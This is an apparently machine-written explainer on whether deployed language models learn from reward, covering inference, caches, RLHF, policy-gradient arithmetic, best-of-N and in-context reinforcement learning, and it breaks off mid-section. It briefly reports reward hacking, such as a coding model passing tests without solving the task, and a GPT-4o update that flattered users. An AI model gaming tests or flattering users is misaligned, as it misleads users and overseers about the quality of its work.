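# Do Deployed Language Models Learn from Reward While in Use?

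## What can change in a deployed language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run such a program to write their replies one piece at a time. Developers produce the program through training, part of which uses reward, a numerical score for an output that makes similar outputs more or less likely in future. They then deploy the model, which means making it available for people to use. Whether reward can still affect the system after deployment depends on which of its parts can change during use.

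### Weights and the forward pass

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The program turns input tokens into output using its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. MIT News puts the number of weights in the billions. A checkpoint is a very large computer file that stores a copy of all the weights at one moment. It can remain after the service that used it has shut down. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

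Running a trained model to get output is inference, and the basic step of inference is the forward pass. The tokens enter as lists of numbers, a stack of layers combines those lists with the weights, and the last layer yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. The intermediate numbers along the way are activations. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

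$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka uses "Time flies" as an example prompt. With invented scores of 3 for "fast", 2 for "by", 0 for "away" and values too low to matter for every other token, the probabilities of those three tokens are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A decoding rule then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Because of sampling, the same question can get two different answers from the same weights.

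This procedure doesn't change any weights. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Inference repeats forward passes and leaves the weights fixed, as the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery explains. Companies could in principle train a model while it is in use, but mostly they don't. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still said that deployed language models "remain largely static". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that the company does not update the weights behind an existing model name, and that a changed model gets a new name.

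### From the keyboard to the reply

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* includes a sample conversation that makes a good test case. The user gives the name Alex and mentions working on machine learning. After the chatbot greets them, the user asks what they said they work on, and the chatbot can answer.

Pressing Enter sends the question to an application, which adds it to the end of a stored transcript. The model has not run since its last forward pass, which completed the greeting and left its weights unchanged. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", and the programmer Simon Willison recommends thinking of a language model as a function call that takes text and returns what comes next.

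So the application has to send the whole transcript again, including the name and the job, along with the new question and often a lot of text that the user never sees. Anthropic explains that on every turn Claude Code, a tool for programmers, sends the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), background on the project, all earlier messages and tool results, and finally the new message. All this text is the context, which is what the model receives to produce its current output. If the software has saved notes about the user, it includes them in the context too.

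*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "model" and "assistant", which are used interchangeably in everyday speech. The model is the network that generates the text, and the assistant is the whole deployed system, including its interface and configuration. The amount of software around the model varies greatly. The assistant in that study passed along a model name, the message history and some sampling settings, and had no tools or user accounts, whereas Claude Code can run programs and edit files.

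Before the model runs, a separate safety classifier may screen the request, and a router may decide which of several models will answer. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT could switch temporarily, message by message, to another model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics.

Then the serving software splits the context into tokens and the model processes them all, a stage called prefill. In each attention layer (the part of the network that relates a token to the ones before it), the model computes a key and a value for every token. These are two lists of numbers used in processing later tokens, and the software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. In Raschka's example, prefill stores keys and values for "Time" and "flies". Once the decoding rule has picked "fast", the next forward pass processes only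 that token and reads the stored keys and values for the other two. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole sequence at every step, starting with "Time flies fast".

The cache grows with every token, but it contains only keys and values computed from the text and the weights, so it gives the model no separate place to store learning. Anthropic keeps a cached opening for five minutes after its last use, or an hour at a higher price. It holds the cache in working memory only, never shares it between organisations, and tells developers that the reply is identical with or without it. If the cache expires while Alex is at lunch, the next reply costs more and takes longer to start, but it still includes the right job, which would be lost if the transcript disappeared.

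The software adds each new token to the context and repeats the loop until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The application writes the reply into the transcript. By then the software has discarded the probabilities of the tokens that were not sampled and all the activations except the keys and values. Every forward pass read the weights, but they are exactly the same as before.

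The transcript lasts as long as the software keeps it. OpenAI stores a response for 30 days by default, but it also offers developers a conversation object that has no such limit and can be reopened in another session or on another device. Even when a developer continues a conversation by sending only a reference to the previous response, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input. In a long conversation, Claude Code eventually replaces the message history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model no longer receives any of that history that the summary leaves out.

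One continuous conversation or task of this kind is a session. When it ends, its context goes too, unless something saves it.

### Where state can sit

In computing, state is whatever a system has stored that can affect what it does next. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, identifies three places where language models hold memory: the weights, the context window and storage outside the network. Listing the activations and cache separately, and adding the other trained parts of the assistant, makes it easier to track what reward could change.

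| Where state sits | What changes it | How long it lasts | Whose conversations it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training; ordinary use leaves them alone | As long as someone keeps the checkpoint | Those of everyone who uses that checkpoint |
| Activations and KV cache | Every forward pass | Activations: moments. Cache: typically minutes, or an hour | The one in progress (reuse elsewhere saves time and leaves the reply unchanged) |
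| Context | Each message, tool result or inserted note | One session, unless something saves it | That session |
| Memory store | Software or a person saving text or data | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Later sessions of the same user or project |
| Other trained parts, such as a router | Separate training by the company | Until the company replaces them | Potentially those of everyone on the service |

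A memory store is text or data that software keeps outside the model between sessions, and it affects the model only through the context. For example, Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions from disk when a session starts. If the programmer edits that file during the session, the model keeps getting the old version until the software reloads it.

Changes to the memory store and the weights both last, but a saved note about Alex appears in Alex's later sessions, while a change to the weights would affect everyone's. That is one reason to keep the weights fixed. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if every piece of user feedback updated the model, bad actors could easily make it racist.

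Whether a memory mechanism changes during use is separate from whether it lasts. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies mechanisms by both properties. It classifies the ordinary KV cache as "online" because it updates during inference, and as short-term because the size of the context window, the storage budget or the end of the session cuts it off. Engineers can make a cache last, but *Learning to Remember* (2026) counts it as long-term memory only when a system explicitly stores it, retrieves it and reuses it across sessions, which the serving arrangements above do not do.

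Some of the other trained parts do learn from live traffic. OpenAI said the router that came with GPT-5 in 2025 did, though the company later withdrew it from free users and those on its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A clearer example comes from Together AI and involves speculative decoding, a common way to make a model generate text faster. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, the large model checks the guesses together, and the software keeps the opening run of guesses that pass. The draft model is normally fixed, but Wang, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training*, built a system called Aurora that keeps training it during use. Accepted tokens count as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative. A separate server updates the draft model and swaps in the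 new weights without interrupting requests. On widely used models, Aurora ran 1.25 times as fast as a well-trained draft model that stayed fixed.

This is learning from reward during use. However, the large model's weights don't change and it still checks every guess, so the learning reduces the waiting time without improving the answer.

### Three claims about reward

Someone who says that a chatbot "runs on reward" could mean any of three things.

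They could mean that reward shaped the model during training. Developers scored the model's outputs, often with a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict how people would rate an output. The developers then made high-scoring outputs more likely through gradient updates, which are small calculated changes to all the weights. This claim is about the past, so it stays true of a checkpoint even if nobody trains it again.

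Or they could mean that the model acts as if it wants reward. A coding model that writes programs to pass the tests without solving the user's actual problem would fit that description. This is a claim about present behaviour, which a model with fixed weights can produce without receiving any reward during use.

The remaining possibility is that reward received now changes what the system does later. For that to happen, the reward signal must alter something stored, and later output must depend on what was altered. Only this possibility is online learning from reward, meaning learning while the system is in use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) applies a similar test to learning at inference time in general, requiring the system to write information back into its weights or some other writable state so that earlier inputs or feedback can influence later behaviour.

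In practice, one of these claims can be true of a system when another is not. Reward shaped a typical chatbot during training, but reward doesn't update its weights while it chats. Aurora's draft model changes with every batch of accepted and rejected tokens, but hardly anyone would say that it wants something.

A chatbot that remembers a user's name is often mistaken for one that learns from reward while in use. The name is either in the transcript of the current session, or software saved it from an earlier session and put it back into the context. Neither process involves reward, because nothing scores the model's output.

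People do get this wrong, though it is hard to tell how often. O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 Python-related conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found 450 in which a user seemed to assume an ability that the assistant lacked. In eight of those, the user assumed that the assistant could look back at a separate, earlier conversation. Logs record only the beliefs that users type out, so this count is a poor measure of how common the belief is. Interviews can reveal more of what people think. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that some participants thought a chatbot's memory was an extension of its training data. Others believed that memory existed only within one dialogue, which underestimates what a product with a memory store can retain.

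The other observation is that a chatbot can give a sloppy answer, get a complaint and then do better. The complaint becomes part of the context, and every later forward pass processes it. A complaint such as "Too long, and you skipped the second file" works as an instruction, and the same words would have worked at the start. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this kind of retention activation memory, meaning that the information stays available in the cached keys and values without any update to the weights. Praise works the same way. Transformer notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not affect its weights at all. In a fresh chat, the model is as likely to give the sloppy answer as before, unless a memory store has carried the complaint over.

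If a user typed only a score, such as "2 out of 10", and the answers got better, the model would be responding to something much closer to reward, even with its weights fixed.

Sometimes a reply improves after a complaint for other reasons. A second sample from the same probabilities can be better by chance, or a router may have sent the message to a stronger model. Anthropic also warns developers that updates to its router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause small differences in behaviour even though the weights haven't changed. Putting the original question to several fresh chats, some with the complaint and some without, would show how much of the improvement is due to the complaint.

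## How does reward change a model in training?

In training, developers turn judgements such as a complaint or a thumbs-up into numbers, and use them to calculate a small change to every weight in the model. A chat service that receives the same kind of feedback normally doesn't change the model's weights.

### From comparisons to a score

The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

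OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", such a model might continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a stage that involves no reward.

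Next, the model generated several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

Training requires scores for far more answers than contractors could read, so OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

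$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The formula gives an answer a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Developers adjust the reward model's weights to raise the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the answers the contractors wrote scored 0 on average.

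To check that the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The 69.6% figure is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other, but the reward model still ranks many answers differently from a given person.

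The last stage needs no new human judgements. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size.

### When a program supplies the reward

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so they don't need a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. For a maths problem, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it could run the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

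In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the program graded all 512. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, so the program graded about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The company later used reward models to train DeepSeek-R1 on general questions, which no program can check. But it used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps with them could lead to hacking.

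Reward shapes some newer models less directly, in part by first shaping other networks. According to Lambert, several companies now use reward to train a set of specialist models, and then train a single model to combine their skills. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

### From the score to the weights

A score of 1 for a correct answer doesn't indicate which of billions of weights should change. Policy-gradient methods work this out. A model's policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. After the model has given an answer and received a reward $r$, the basic update is

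$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, has one entry for each weight. Together, the entries give the direction in which to move the weights to make this answer more likely. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far to move them. The baseline $b$ is roughly the reward the model would get on average, and the difference $r - b$ is the advantage. The update makes the answer more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

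A toy model with two possible answers, A and B, shows the arithmetic. Its only weights are the two answers' scores, called logits. Both are 0, so the formula that converts scores into probabilities gives each answer 50%. Suppose the model samples A and gets a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1.

The advantage is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. For this formula, the gradient of A's log-probability is $1 - p_A = 0.5$ for A's logit and $-p_B = -0.5$ for B's. So the changes are

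$$\Delta z_A = 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25 \qquad \Delta z_B = 1 \times 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$$

and the new probability of A is

$$p_A = \frac{e^{0.25}}{e^{0.25} + e^{-0.25}} \approx 62\%$$

The two stored numbers have now changed. Every later session that uses them starts with A at 62%, whoever the user is, and the reward can be thrown away.

Sampling B, with a reward of 0, would have led to the same update, because the advantage of −0.5 would have moved the model away from B. Without a baseline, sampling A would move the logits by 0.5 and sampling B would not move them. The average change is 0.25 with or without a baseline, but the updates vary more without one. This is why Lambert describes baselines as a way to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient.

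Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds a value model, another network that estimates the baseline at each token. PPO also limits how much the model can change in response to one batch of answers. To do this, it divides an output's current probability by the probability it had when the model sampled it. Once this ratio passes a limit, such as 1.2, for a good output, that output has no further effect. In the toy model, the ratio after one step is 62/50, or about 1.24, so PPO would not take a second step from the same sample.

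Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-R1 used, keeps the limit and drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights, even though each one is the maximum.

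### Reward as a multiplier

In the update formula, $r$ appears only as a multiplier on the gradient. The probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ depends on the prompt, the answer and the weights, so the model can compute it without information about the reward. Lambert's sample code follows the same pattern in three lines, which add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, multiply the sum by the advantage and run the backward pass. The code never turns the reward into tokens for the model to process.

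In the InstructGPT setup, the model received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model produced a score, and the episode ended. The model didn't run again in that episode, so it couldn't have taken the score as input. The prompt template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero contains a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, instructions for where to put the reasoning and the answer, and the question, with no mention of a score or a grader.

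Large training systems often use separate machines for generating answers and learning from them. According to Lambert, processors called actors generate the answers, while others called learners calculate the updates and send the actors new weights. An actor runs inference, just as a deployed model does, and the learning affects it through the new weights it receives.

Reward can therefore shape a model that has never received any text about reward. But developers can also put scores in the prompt, and a model may be able to infer from a task how someone will grade its answer. The formula therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether trained models want reward.

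If the toy model, with its logits reset to 0 and 0, runs in a product with fixed weights, a user's thumbs-up on answer A doesn't change it. The application may save the click in a database, perhaps as the number 1, but no software calculates a gradient. The logits stay at 0 and 0, and the probability of A is still 50% in the next session, as it would be after a thousand more clicks.

### What a deployed system would need

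To repeat the training step during use, the company running the product would need five things:

1. A recorded reward that it can match to a particular answer. Many products already collect this through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
2. The stored prompt and answer, along with the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it sampled. PPO and GRPO need these old probabilities for their ratio. The company could recalculate them later from the same checkpoint, but Lambert notes that serving software and training software can give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.
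3. A backward pass. The server has discarded most of the activations by the time the user reacts, so the training software has to run the stored text through the model again before it can calculate the gradient.
4. An optimizer, the program that turns gradients into actual changes to the weights. Common optimizers also keep running averages for every weight, which takes a lot of memory.
5. A way to put the new weights into service, on every machine that runs the model.

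The thumbs-up in the example met only the first requirement and perhaps part of the second. One reason for leaving out the rest is the extra computation. Serving a chatbot requires running forward passes through one model, while PPO can involve four: the model in training, the reward model, the value model and a frozen earlier copy that the algorithm uses to penalise the model for drifting too far. A single click is also weak evidence about which answers are better. The coding company Cursor does retrain a model on its users' reactions, but it needs large batches of them because the signal is noisy, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

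Users also share the same weights, so in the toy model, one user's approval would raise A to 62% for everyone, including people who would have preferred B. A company could avoid this by keeping a full copy of the model for each user, but it would have to store and load billions of weights per person.

Any change to shared weights needs testing, because an update that improves one behaviour can damage another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before a release: automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, and a comparison of the old and new versions with a small number of users. In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model did well in the automated tests and the user comparison, but after release it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Three days after completing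 the rollout, OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If the weights changed after every click, OpenAI would have no stable version to test, and it would be much harder to find the update that caused a problem.

Training on reward can also make a model forget skills, because it uses the same weights for many tasks and an update based on one kind of answer can worsen others. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model became worse than the original GPT-3 during RLHF on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on text like GPT-3's original training data. A system that learned only from users' recent clicks would lack such protection unless its developers added it.

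Because of these obstacles, companies usually collect users' reactions first and do any training separately, on a copy of the model that they can test before users get it. The obstacles don't make updating during use impossible.

### Choosing among answers during use

A deployed product can also use a reward model without any training. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software shows the user the highest-scoring one. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as using the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective".

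Best-of-N can have a large effect on what the user gets. Suppose the toy model still gives A and B 50% each, and a reward model always scores A higher. With two samples, the user gets B only if both samples are B, so the chance of getting A is $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. With four samples, it is about 94%. Both are higher than the 62% from the training step. But the logits are still 0 and 0, so if the company switches the reward model off, the next user gets A half the time.

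The same thing happens on real tasks. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes an AI agent that fixes software bugs. The agent solved 60.6% of a standard set of problems with one attempt at each, and 66.4% when a separately trained critic chose among five attempts. The underlying model was the same in both cases, so the agent had not become better at writing fixes, and solving earlier problems did not help it with later ones.

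Using a reward model to choose among answers is selection rather than learning, because the reward affects only the current choice. The reward model scores each answer, and the software compares the scores and can then discard them along with the answers it didn't choose. Running the system again with the same prompt gives each possible answer the same probability as before. The user's reaction has no effect either, because the weights of both the reward model and the language model are fixed.

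Like training, selection can favour bad answers when the score is flawed. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, tested three language models on 1,319 school-level maths problems, with 512 stored answers to each. As N, the number of answers to choose from, increased, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the proportion of chosen answers that were correct peaked and then fell. A larger N makes it more likely that the options include a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

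How serious this is depends partly on what people measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for winning head-to-head comparisons between answers. The two results are compatible because both require developers to choose N. If selection exploits a flaw in the reward model, the company can fix the problem by changing N or replacing the reward model, but neither change undoes the effect on the weights if training has already exploited the flaw.

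Some systems combine a fixed language model with a part that learns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, keep the language model's weights fixed and train small value functions, which estimate how promising an answer is and guide the search for a good one. In each round of training, the language model produces candidates, and the method resamples them using the current value functions and fits a new value function to the result. Reward therefore changes the stored value functions, and this happens before use. If a company kept training the value functions on users' reactions, the assistant as a whole would be learning from reward during use, even though the language model never changed.

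Selection can also be the first half of a training step. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers, keep the good ones and train a model on them. Lambert reports that DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples this way while making DeepSeek-R1. Until that training starts, the model's chance of producing another good answer stays the same.

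## Can a model with fixed weights learn from reward within a conversation?

A score that a user types into the chat becomes part of the model's context, while a thumbs-up that goes only into a database never reaches the model. Whether the score improves later answers depends on how training has set the weights to respond to it. In 2016, researchers built small networks that learned from reward while their weights stayed fixed. Researchers still disagree about how far ordinary language models can do the same.

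### Learning in the activations

The simplest test is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability that the player doesn't know, and otherwise gives 0. A player with 100 pulls has to try both arms and then favour the one that seems better.

Keeping count is enough to play fairly well. The player can estimate an arm's chance of paying as

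$$\frac{\text{wins} + 1}{\text{pulls} + 2}$$

which is the correct estimate for someone who starts out considering every probability equally likely. Suppose arm A has paid twice in three pulls, and arm B has paid on its only pull. The estimates are 60% for A and 67% for B, so a player who goes by them picks B. If B had paid nothing, its estimate would be 33% and the player would pick A. The reward changes the choice, but the formula stays the same. Only the record of past pulls is different.

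A network with fixed weights can work in a similar way, with its weights serving as the formula and its activations holding the record. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. At every step, the network received its last action, the reward for that action and the step number. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, and each episode had a new pair of payout probabilities. Because the better arm varied between episodes, a fixed preference for one arm could not earn much. Training therefore favoured weights that made the network's choices depend on the rewards so far in the episode.

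The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits, clearing the hidden state before each one. The network lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the researchers withheld the reward input but kept the other inputs, the network performed at chance.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach. With ten arms and 100 pulls, its network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. The same kind of network closed this gap when the researchers trained it to imitate the Gittins index, so the gap came from the training algorithm rather than from a limit on what a fixed network can compute.

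The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two learning processes here, slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. The fast process can differ a lot from the slow one that produced it. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, one of 11 arms always gave a small reward, but the size of that reward showed which other arm gave a reward of 5. The trained network pulled the low-reward arm once and then chose the best one. In another experiment, the reward probabilities drifted, and the network gave recent rewards more weight in episodes where the drift was fast. But the fast process also depends on the tasks used in training. Networks trained on bandits with linked arms, where one arm being good meant the other was bad, did worse on bandits with independent arms.

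There is a similar idea in neuroscience. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) that the brain chemical dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which can then learn new tasks quickly through its activity alone.

### Reward as part of the input

The behaviour of such a system is a policy that depends on the task and on everything that has happened so far:

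$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, C_t) \qquad C_t = (y_1, r_1, y_2, r_2, \ldots, y_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the next action or answer, and $C_t$ is the record of earlier answers and their rewards. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the RL² network in nearly the same notation. Ordinary training uses reward to change the weights $\theta$, but this formula keeps $\theta$ fixed and takes reward as an input. As $C_t$ grows, the probabilities can change, and if they shift towards answers that earn more reward, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

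Language models are transformers, which lack the hidden state that recurrent networks carry from step to step but can use attention to access everything earlier in their context. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that a transformer can acquire an in-context learning procedure by imitation. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved the full histories, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions improve over time, the transformer must output slightly better actions than those in its context to predict accurately.

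At test time, the transformer started each new task with fixed weights and an empty context, to which the software added the transformer's actions and rewards after each step. One test used a ten-armed bandit in which the even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, whereas the odd-numbered arms had been better 95% of the time in training. A preference stored in the weights would therefore have led to the wrong arms. The transformer still learned to choose well, and performed better under this reversal than an RL² network. A transformer trained only on experts' actions did poorly, as expected, because expert records contain no improvement to imitate.

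These results prove that a model with fixed weights can learn from reward, but not that every transformer does. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that Algorithm Distillation can require the histories of thousands of training runs, and that the ability to adapt in context can fade as training continues and the network relies more on what its weights contain. Developers train language models mostly on ordinary text, which isn't designed to teach them to learn from reward.

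### Accounts of in-context learning

Language models adapt to examples in their context. A model that receives three English words with their French translations will usually translate a fourth. The three main accounts of how this works lead to different expectations about learning from reward.

The first is pattern copying. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are parts of attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. If the context contains "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". Induction heads make a model repeat material from its context, but they do not by themselves explain why it would repeat an answer that scored 9 more often than one that scored 2.

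According to the second account, which Xie and colleagues (2022) developed, the context works as evidence about which task the text belongs to. If $k$ stands for the possible tasks that the model learned in training, then

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \sum_k P(y \mid x, k)\, P(k \mid C)$$

The examples in $C$ change only the last factor, the probability of each task. A score could help in the same way, by making some interpretations of the task more likely than others. But it could not lead the model to an answer that had negligible probability under every task in the sum.

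The third account is implicit gradient descent. Attention layers can perform the same arithmetic as a training step on a small temporary model that fits the examples. The parameters of this small model are held in the activations. If language models work like this, something close to real training would happen as the model processes the context, and its results would disappear afterwards.

Much of the evidence for this account comes from transformers trained on small mathematical problems, and training on text might not lead to the same mechanism. Even on those problems, gradient descent is one candidate among several. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear regression could implement gradient descent, ordinary least squares or ridge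 regression. These methods often give similar predictions, so matching one method's predictions is weak evidence that a model uses that method.

Another problem for the gradient descent account is that the order of examples can strongly affect a language model's output, while a gradient step computed on all the examples together gives the same result in any order. However, gradient descent on one example at a time also depends on order. Min and colleagues (2022) found something harder to explain: examples still helped language models when the correct labels were replaced with random ones. A procedure that fitted the labels should have got much worse. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models follow wrong labels more closely than small ones do, so whether the account holds may depend on model size.

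As with labels, an answer in the context might help the model just by being there, whatever reward is shown next to it.

### Evidence that language models improve from scores

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most optimistic results. In its procedure, a language model answers a question and gets a number after the word "Reward", with no criticism in words. The next prompt contains the task, all the earlier answers with their rewards, and an instruction. In the main version, the instruction alternates between asking for an answer completely different from all the earlier ones and asking for an answer that will earn a higher reward.

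Song and colleagues compared this with best-of-N sampling and with two methods that use verbal feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, it writes a reflection on each attempt, and that reflection goes into the context for the next one. The table shows the results on Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. Both columns count the best attempt so far on each problem.

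| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Earlier answers with rewards | 90% | 88 |

In the third benchmark, creative writing, the model had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a different one of four unrelated sentences. An automated judge preferred the new method's passages to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons, to Self-Refine's in 86% and to best-of-N's in 94%.

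The 90% figure is the share of puzzles solved by at least one of 50 attempts, not the chance that the last answer was right. One correct attempt was also enough for Best-of-N, because the researchers picked its best answer with a program that checks solutions. The difference between 49% and 90% therefore shows that attempts made with the earlier ones in context were more likely to include a correct solution than independent attempts.

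It is less clear how much of this is due to the rewards. In Game of 24, the rewards came from GPT-4.1, the same model that was solving the puzzles. It was given a different prompt and rated whether each step could still lead to 24. An instruction to try something completely different could also, by itself, help a model find a solution within 50 attempts. Song and colleagues tested that instruction without rewards, and the method did significantly worse. Performance also dropped when they set all rewards to zero, but zeros mark good attempts as failures, so random rewards would have been a better comparison.

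Their strongest evidence comes from a task in which the reward was the only source of information. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, and had to write their abstracts. The reward was the proportion of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and Reflexion reached 0.46. When the context included earlier attempts and their rewards, the score kept rising over 200 rounds and reached 0.59. Extra words don't lower this kind of score, so some of the gain could have come from longer abstracts.

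The method also worked with openly available models. Qwen3-32B solved 9% of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition in a single attempt. With rewards in the context, it solved 33%, compared with 23% for Reflexion and 17% for Self-Refine. The advantage mostly disappeared when the model reasoned at length before answering. It then solved 60% both with rewards and with Reflexion, and Self-Refine did slightly better on another competition.

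### Evidence that the scores hardly matter

In October 2026, Kwon, Koh and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) published *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They gave each model its earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, rewards flipped so that the best attempt had the lowest score, or no rewards. The main experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and on two sets of programming problems, where the reward was the proportion of tests that the code passed.

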